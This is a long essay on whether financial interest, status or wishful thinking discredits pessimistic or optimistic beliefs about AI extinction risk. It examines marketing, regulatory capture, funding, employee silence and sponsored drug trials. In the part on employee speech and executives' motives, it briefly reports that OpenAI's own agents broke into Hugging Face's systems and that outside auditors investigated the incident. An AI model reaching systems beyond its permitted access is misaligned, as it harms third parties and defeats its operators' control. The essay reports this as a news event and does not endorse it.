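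Self-interest could explain why someone believes that AI is dangerous, why he says so, or why other people repeat it. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof won't last the winter, for example, has an obvious motive for saying so, but he may have formed the opinion by climbing up and looking. If a trade magazine prints his warning, the editor has motives of her own. Only an explanation of the belief itself supplies the causal premise in Kahane's schema, so only that kind of explanation could show that the believer's confidence is unjustified. The motives for voicing or repeating a warning matter to the audience, who have to decide how much weight to give it.

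### Fear as advertising

In 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the press, argued in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* that frightening people was part of OpenAI's marketing strategy. Her main example was Sam Altman, who had been telling interviewers that he was a little scared of what his company was making. She quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thought Altman needn't worry about scaring off customers "when what you're selling is the fearsome power" of the product. As a precedent, she cites Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that many people once believed had used Facebook to swing elections. The reporter Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm helped Facebook, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

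The precedent is a good one, but it supports less than Weiss-Blatt wants. Most of the people who raised the alarm about Facebook were its critics, and they earned nothing from its advertising. So an alarm can evidently benefit a company that didn't start it, even when people believe it for reasons that have nothing to do with the company's sales.

Ball says the industry itself imposed the extinction story, but he is mainly describing how that story gets amplified. He complains that politicians and broadcasters have let the industry set the terms of the debate. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter was too stunned to ask how anyone had arrived at it. Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".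 If producers assume that whoever builds a machine knows best what it will do, the builders' opinions will reach more people than they should, whether alarming or soothing. Ball also suggests that the executives have come to believe their own myth. That is a claim about why they hold the belief, and it would be more convincing if they had started to fear AI only after they began selling it.

The fear mostly came first, as Krueger told the Canadian committee. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction and gives its sources. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly until it far surpassed its makers. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have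 reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom combined these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. None of the three was selling a chatbot when he wrote. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Altman is a weaker example. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he announced OpenAI only ten months later.

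A company can still take up an old argument because it has become useful, so these dates don't show that an executive is sincere today. His company's conduct is better evidence. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A firm that regarded its employees' fears as free publicity would have had little reason to do that, although it might prefer the vague fears of its chief executive to the specific ones of its engineers. Nor did the warnings obviously work as advertising in September 2026. Lennard (2026) concedes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell amid the warnings. By October, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*, politicians in Washington had begun to see the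 industry's leaders as a "monumental political liability".

### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, applied the term to Amodei's November proposals. Sacks wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt to their own needs. For example, if audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

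Much therefore depends on who has to comply. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in 2026, Amodei asked for compulsory testing only of models above some threshold of computing power. A bill that Anthropic drafted in the autumn set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic used to train a model. Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold. But he also allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable" for companies truly at the frontier, and a threshold that rose over time would meet much of his objection. VandeHei and Allen also mention a safety reason to include small models, which is that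 people can download some of them and customize them until few guardrails are left.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft for the opposite reason. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised revisions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Criticism from both directions is closer here to what a believer in capture would predict than to a sign of balance, since the largest company should want a bill that burdens small companies and leaves it free to release what it likes.

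Amodei's November text fits that prediction less well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have met that minimum. A company looking mainly for protection would ask Congress to overrule the states and to treat compliance as a defense in court. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate, strongly supports both of Amodei's positions.

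Dave Karpf makes the most interesting version of the charge because he thinks Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) examined the proposals Amodei had published in September and found that all of them would benefit Anthropic, which already did the testing and auditing that Amodei wanted the government to impose on everyone. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote. He was especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator doing similar work in the same office for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it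 approved.

That is a serious objection to the policy, but it is weaker as evidence about Amodei's motives. An executive who sincerely thought testing was necessary would introduce it in his own company first and then ask for it everywhere, so the match between Anthropic's practice and its proposals is about as likely if he is sincere as if he is scheming. A proposal that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be stronger evidence of sincerity. The proposed wait before a company can use a new model to help build the next one perhaps comes closest, because the company with the best model has the most to lose from it, though a general slowdown would also help that company stay ahead.

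In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen had already argued that warnings about AI come from both sincere and self-interested people. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because closed shops sent them customers. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from startups and free software. He expects only the bootleggers to get what they want.

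This theory assumes the Baptists are sincere and explains why a law passes, not why anyone disapproves of drink. A bootlegger's profits also have no bearing on whether drink is harmful. The same limit applies to Sacks's points about fixed costs, which would fall unevenly even if the models were lethal. Sacks thinks the fears are overblown, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that they were "becoming a panic", but he needs a separate argument about the risks themselves to show that. Other critics accept the capture story and want regulation anyway. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that none is needed, and only wants someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, even considers "capture" the wrong word, because big business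 created these rules and doesn't need to capture them.

### Distraction from present harms

Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. Part of her evidence is that the executives issued their warnings just as Americans of different political views were uniting against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Coxon's resignation explains the timing at least as well, since Amodei (2026) published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after it, in the middle of the uproar. Amodei himself gave a different reason, that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

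Lennard says that her point holds regardless of what the executives believe, and on this she is right. Swoboda and colleagues make the reason plain by writing the distraction argument out in steps. Slightly reworded, it goes:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
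   - AI companies steer the discussion toward future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their proposed laws on possible future developments.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

Each line of the argument is about the consequences of talking about a danger. Adding the premise "AI will probably kill everyone by 2040" would contradict none of them, and the conclusion would still follow. The argument therefore gives no reason to lower an estimate of the risk, and it isn't meant to. But how much the argument should matter in practice depends on that estimate. If a fire alarm distracts a plumber from a leak, whether anyone should mind depends on whether there is a fire.

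Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument even as a claim about consequences. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was the cause, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually did so while playing down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Public interest in AI ethics also did not seem to shrink as worry about extinction grew. The paper does accept that the two concerns can compete for some resources, because work such as cleaning biased text out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

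Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, but anyone can check the numbered steps without trusting him. The paper's age is a bigger weakness, because its evidence stops in 2024 and some later events support Lennard. In late September 2026, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. The second effect on the list, that executives dominate the discussion while the industry regulates itself, looks more real now than it did when Swoboda and colleagues doubted it.

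Calling a belief "convenient" can also lead people to mistake its benefits for its cause. Umbrella sellers profit from rain, but their profits don't cause it. The social theorist Jon Elster objected to a style of explanation in the social sciences that makes this mistake. He argued that the benefits of a belief or custom can't explain why it exists unless some mechanism lets those benefits help produce or sustain it. Lennard doesn't describe such a mechanism and doesn't need to for her purposes, but a debunker would need to.

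### Funding, careers and status

One such route would be to pay people who hold the belief. Weiss-Blatt thinks the worst doomers are those for whom panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". Her examples are Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a campaigner who moved from the dangers of social media to those of AI. She also looks at who funded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 demanded a six-month pause in AI training. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and his foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million budget in 2021. Andreessen likewise wrote that people who research AI risk for a living are paid to be doomers.

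Of the explanations from self-interest, this is the best candidate for a true debunking argument. Someone whose salary, friends and reputation depend on AI being dangerous has a reason to go on believing it, and would have the same reason if AI were harmless. But the evidence shows only that some believers earn money from their belief, which would also be true if people who were already worried about AI looked for work on it. Musk's donations can't have caused his own fear. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner and grew alarmed over the next few years. A salary might help explain why he has stayed alarmed, but it doesn't obviously explain why he changed his mind.

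The financial incentive also matters more in this field than in some others. A volcanologist's grants depend on volcanoes being dangerous, but eruptions regularly reveal mistakes in volcanology. Nothing comparable tests a forecast of human extinction, so a bias from funding could go uncorrected for a long time.

Status is harder to trace than money. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, notes that Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spent years battling critics who doubted that a computer could ever mimic the human mind. Having won, they "appear deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits. The essay also cites the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries", for problems that it would be nice to have. Such pride could distort their judgment as the vanity that Ball describes could.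 Yann LeCun's example counts against this explanation. He fought the same critics and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he compares AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion.

Warning about AI is often against a person's financial interests. On Karpf's figures, an engineer who evaluates models for an outside body may earn a fraction of what she could make by building them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, though at 75 he had little career left to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, expecting this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) Sacrifices like these are good evidence of sincerity and make it unlikely that money caused the belief, but they don't show that the belief is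 true, because people have given up far more for false ones. Status could still be a motive, since Coxon, who lost shares, gained an enormous audience.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement asking governments to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it, as well as executives. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many of these signatories don't share the executives' possible interests. A professor may gain grants and invitations by being alarming, but can also become well known by telling people not to be alarmed, as Marcus and LeCun have.

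There is less evidence of sacrifice by executives. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and he confirms that it recently postponed releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, Wallens (2026) asks why companies that expect extinction don't shut their systems down. Amodei answers that if responsible companies stopped, authoritarian states would build AI first, and that he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build it safely. This answer suits his financial interests, since he has shares to sell, and pessimists have their own debunking argument about that. But the answer is coherent. Someone who wants every company to slow down, but doesn't want to do it alone, has a reason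 to ask for a law.

### Sincere people in a filtered crowd

Critics can grant that everyone is sincere and still suspect the influence of money. When a BBC interviewer protested that he did not censor himself, Noam Chomsky replied that he was sure the man believed everything he said, but that someone with different beliefs would not have been sitting in that chair. On this view, AI companies don't have to make anyone lie or change their mind. They can hire people who already hold useful beliefs and give them a platform. This is also the kind of mechanism Elster demanded, since the benefit to the company helps explain which believers prosper.

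Amodei himself supplies some evidence for this case. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why they chose Anthropic. Anthropic's public concern about risk therefore helps it hire, and the people it hires are likely to be concerned already. Mowshowitz points out that a candidate who knows Anthropic wants people who fit its culture may praise its precautions just to get the job, and that other companies may then overestimate how much such precautions matter to recruits.

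The philosopher Elliott Sober gives an example of what this kind of selection can explain. Suppose a school admits children to a classroom only if they can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can, which depends on lessons, parents and practice. Similarly, Anthropic's hiring could explain why so many of its employees are worried without explaining why Hubinger is. If he reached his view by good reasoning, the company's motives for employing him don't change how well justified it is.

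An outsider should infer less from many people agreeing if those people were selected for their views. Suppose 1,000 researchers separately study whether AI will cause human extinction, and 100 conclude that it is fairly likely to. If one company hires only from the 100, and broadcasters interview only that company's staff, viewers will hear complete agreement on a view that nine in ten researchers reject. They would have heard the same agreement if 500 had been worried, or only 50, so they can learn hardly anything about the proportion of worried researchers in the field from the number on television. They would need a survey of researchers who weren't chosen for their opinions.

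Real companies, however, filter in both directions. A researcher who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone will probably refuse to help build it, and some employees who come to think so leave, as Coxon did. So Anthropic may employ unusually few people who have no fear of AI and unusually few who are as frightened as Yudkowsky. An outsider who knows only that the company attracts worried people can't tell whether its employees' average estimate of the danger is too high or too low.

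## The case that optimism about AI follows money and wishes

An AI company may profit from fear, but it also needs customers who trust its products, engineers willing to build them and governments that leave it alone. It can find these more easily if people think AI is safe. Pessimists can therefore make a debunking argument of their own. Besides financial interests, they can point out that optimists may be under pressure from employers, may want their life's work to have been good, or may have had faith in progress long before they thought about AI.

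### What employees can say

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and know far more than the public about the dangers of their systems, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from sharing what they know. They asked companies to provide anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to punish critics by interfering with "any vested economic benefit", such as shares. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

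They had some reason to. Quartz reported that OpenAI had tied its staff's equity to agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused, though the company had said shortly before the letter that it would stop doing so. Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish.

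However, a wish to avoid oversight is a motive for keeping quiet, and an executive who has it may privately be terrified. The letter helps explain why outsiders don't hear all the bad news that insiders know, but not why any particular optimist feels safe.

A similar dispute began in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI said in a statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls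 at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

The researchers replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that OpenAI was still making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak said a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. The researchers wrote that board members and senior executives knew about the talks, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang still had access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting,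 because the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to exclude outside auditors, though the company told NPR that it remained committed to safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

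These accounts are closer than they sound. The researchers don't deny handling sensitive material but say they followed the rules of the time, and outsiders can't settle that without the specifics. But if the dismissals have frightened the people who stayed at OpenAI, as the three researchers say, outsiders should read less into their silence, whichever account is right.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has a serious safety problem. If staff feel free to talk, there might be an 80% chance that somebody would speak out about a real problem within a year, and a 5% chance that somebody would raise a false alarm. A year of silence should then lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 17%. If fear for their jobs cuts those chances to 20% and 1%, the same silence should lower it only to about 45%. An optimist who relies on the absence of complaints should therefore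 find out how much staff would risk by complaining.

### Shares and good works

Money can also influence who becomes a prominent optimist. Suppose one investor gives an AI catastrophe no chance and buys all the AI shares he can, while another gives it a 30% chance and buys half as many. If AI goes well, the first ends up richer and more influential. If it kills everyone, the second is no better off for his caution. Investors who misjudge a rival or a recession lose out to those who judge better, but investors who ignore extinction never lose out to those who took it seriously because extinction happened. The most successful AI investors will therefore tend to be people who ignored it, whether or not they were right to. As with Sober's classroom, this explains why successful investors tend to be optimists, but not why any particular investor is one.

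The economist Bryan Caplan argued that voters indulge in pleasant beliefs about politics because one vote almost never decides an election, so being wrong does the voter almost no harm. An engineer with shares in the large laboratory where she works is in much the same position. Her opinion about extinction hardly affects whether it happens, but it does affect whether she can enjoy her work and keep her shares with a clear conscience.

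Experimental evidence suggests that interests distort forecasts. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, pairs of participants read the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One participant represented the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, their predictions were more than twice as far apart as when they learned them afterward, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6%. Knowing their roles had evidently affected how they read the evidence. If AI researchers respond the same way, someone who thought hard about extinction before joining a laboratory should be less biased than someone who first considered it as a shareholder.

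Researchers can want their work to have been good even if they own no shares in an AI company. On leaving Google, Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He had strong reason to want AI to be harmless and became a pessimist anyway, so people can resist this wish.

### A creed of progress

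Some optimists write as if they were professing a faith. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe". In The Immanent Frame, Van Geuns finds a "creedal note" in it and points out that "We believe in evolution" appears twice. Andreessen believes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" among the names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign to demoralize people about technology.

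That list gives a debunker the best opening. Someone who has decided in advance that warnings are propaganda will stay optimistic whether or not AI is dangerous, so his optimism comes from an off-track process. But Andreessen also makes a first-order argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he wrote that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a category error because a machine has none of the drives that evolution gave to living things. Pessimists can answer with Omohundro's argument about self-protection, and neither argument depends on anybody's faith.

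Belief in progress also doesn't reliably predict who is optimistic about AI. Van Geuns finds the same prophetic tone in Altman, who has announced an "intelligence age", and in Amodei, who writes that humanity was already headed for a better world and that AI "gets us there more quickly". Amodei believes in progress about as fervently as Andreessen does, yet he wants the government to be able to block risky training.

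Evidence does support faith in progress. In 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and fewer than one in twenty do now, largely because of technologies that frightened some people when they were new. An optimist can fairly extrapolate from that, although no past technology could have outwitted its makers.

### What drug trials show about interest

Most of these explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on AI researchers. In medicine, people have measured the effect of money for more than 25 years. The philosopher Sergio Sismondo explains in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that this is possible because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare.

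In 2017, Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sismondo puts the number of trials involved at more than 8,000. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports that sponsored studies found the company's product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 other studies found a drug effective, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would.

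The usual signs of a poor study didn't account for the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up, and better at keeping people from knowing who received which treatment (blinding). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83). The reviewers listed other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the choice of question, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin", according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

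Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harms, and the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether sponsors make their products look safer. Such comparisons also don't rule out the innocent explanation that companies might pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

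Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this by finding psychiatric drugs that had been tested against each other in trials with different sponsors. For example, according to ScienceBlog, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, but across the whole data set a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Part of the reason was publication bias, the tendency for some results to go unpublished.

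Explanations that trace a conclusion to someone's interests rarely have this much support. Researchers had a comparison group without the interest, held the product constant, and identified part of the mechanism. The bias also persists in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded entirely by companies and 80% of those funded partly by companies.

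Little of this applies directly to a forecast that AI won't kill everyone. A drug company can choose the dose, the rival drug and the analysis, but a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% makes no such choices. Researchers also can't check thousands of extinction forecasts against the outcome to see whether shareholders erred more. The findings apply much better to an AI lab's tests of its own models, because those are studies of a product by its manufacturer. The medical evidence is a good precedent for somewhat discounting a company's reassuring test results, but dismissing them would go too far, since even sponsored trials usually contain information.

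Evidence about experts' judgments is closer to what the debunker needs. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers funded by soda companies are much more likely to conclude, when they review the literature, that there is no clear link between sugar and obesity. Reviewers don't run the trials, so the difference must come from which studies they include and how they interpret them. The researchers may be sincere, and companies may simply fund the ones whose work suits them. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an earlier article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

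### Optimists without shares and shareholders without optimism

If working for a company made people optimistic, researchers in industry should be less worried than researchers in universities. Katja Grace and colleagues found no such difference when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Both groups gave a median of 5% for human extinction from AI, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and the proportion was similar in universities and industry, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

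Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, but fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, so this small gap could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents were also less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time.

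These surveys are a weak test of the effect of shares, because "industry" includes people who have never owned stock in an AI laboratory. They are a better test of the wish explanation, because everyone who has made a career in AI, including a professor, would like it to be good. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that 87% of the researchers in the London survey thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, although 77% of them worked in universities or research organizations. Only 57% of the British public agreed. Wishful thinking would produce such a gap, but there are other possible explanations. Scientists are usually more positive than the public about new technologies and know more about them, and people who think a technology is harmful seldom go into it. The question was also about AI's effects as a whole, so a researcher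 could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still be among the 87%.

Optimists with a financial stake in AI can also have arguments for their views. Yann LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta before starting his own AI company. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning that he and other guests gave on a popular podcast. LeCun expects that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Those are claims about technology and markets, and his financial stake doesn't make them less likely to be true.

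The most striking counterexamples are people who have large stakes in AI and are alarmed by it. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei signed, and so did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a comment about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

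However, the employees asked only for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement themselves, Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so their staff risked little by signing. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's lost shares. They also don't show how common alarm is, because colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed or just been busy. But they do show that a fortune in AI shares doesn't reliably make people say that all is well.

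### One executive and two profit motives

Some critics think that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors and get the rules they want, while others think they play it down for the same reasons. Both groups can cite Amodei, who has promised prosperity, peace and the spread of democracy but has also called for a slowdown. A critic could say that his promises and his warnings of disaster were both meant to appeal to investors, who like the prospect of paradise and the power that such a danger implies.

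No theory can make both a warning and a reassurance probable. Suppose Amodei is about to give a speech that will do one or the other, and that if he is sincere the odds are even. A critic who thinks he speaks for profit, and that fear is profitable, might give a warning a 90% chance, which leaves 10% for reassurance. If he warns, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favor of her theory. If he reassures, it is 0.2, and she should become much less confident in the theory. She can't count both speeches as confirmation, because giving each a 90% chance would make the chances add up to 180%. She could say instead that profit might lead him to do either, with even odds, but then the ratio is 1 in both cases and she learns nothing about his motives from the speech.

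A more specific theory can better explain what executives say. For example, they might talk about danger to lawmakers and about safety to customers. Much of what they say fits this pattern, but sincere executives could follow it too. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger that the danger lies in future models will reassure today's customers and warn lawmakers.

Another possibility is that vague fears help business while specific findings hurt it. OpenAI's conduct partly fits this, since it endorsed the July letter and two months later dismissed people who had been sharing details with outsiders. But in July it also disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. The theory predicts that OpenAI would have kept the break-in quiet if it could, though perhaps it couldn't because another company's servers were involved.

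A better test is to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. Tobacco companies disputed the dangers of smoking for years, and lawsuits later revealed internal documents, including a 1969 memo with the line "Doubt is our product". Litigation has also revealed some of OpenAI's early correspondence. In May 2015, before the company existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

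This email is consistent with the alarm Altman had expressed in public three months earlier. It counts against both the theory that he invented the fear to sell a product and the theory that self-interest kept him from feeling it. Self-interest could much more easily have shaped his next thought. A person who wants to build a dangerous machine doesn't have to believe it is harmless if he can believe it is inevitable, and he would find that belief just as comforting if it were false. The signatories of the July letter likewise wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They may well be right, but much of the pressure on each company comes from other companies whose employees also signed.

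## The case for setting origins aside and judging only the arguments

Altman may have found it comforting to think that nobody could stop AI. But whether anybody could have stopped it in 2015 depended on governments, chip factories and rival laboratories, not on his comfort. Many philosophers and several well-known writers on AI risk would likewise say that most explanations of why people hold their views on AI have no bearing on whether those views are true. The explanations may matter to a biographer, but anyone who wants to know what AI will do should set them aside and examine the arguments.

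### Bulverism

The novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis gave this position its most famous statement in a 1941 essay. He imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance, while someone else suspects wishful thinking. The only way to find out whether the man is right, Lewis wrote in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself". The man's psychology becomes relevant only after someone has found a mistake in the arithmetic, when it may help to explain the error.

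Lewis called the opposite procedure Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. When Ezekiel was five, his father maintained that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." As Worldview Bulletin quotes the story, the boy saw at once that he need never refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong, explain the error, and have the world at his feet. According to the John Locke Foundation's *That's not an argument* (2019), Lewis was aiming at the Freudians and Marxists of his day. The father was right about triangles, but the mother could have given the same explanation if he had been wrong.

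Hamiel's article on Coxon and the "absolutely preposterous" idea of extinction closely fits this description. Pessimists do the same when they assume that AI is deadly and ask only why optimists fail to see it.

A careful debunker doesn't do this, however, because Kahane's schema doesn't assume that the belief is false. Lewis was right that nobody can explain an error before finding one, but people can still question a source before finding an error. If the man in his example had read his balance off a banking app, and then learned that the app was showing every customer the same figure, he should have doubted the balance before adding up any receipts.

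### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science reached a similar position in a different way. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, meaning how someone came by a theory, from the context of justification, meaning what supports it. Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul. He apparently wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his. Srinivasan remarks that if Reichenbach was right, this history is irrelevant to whether his distinction holds.

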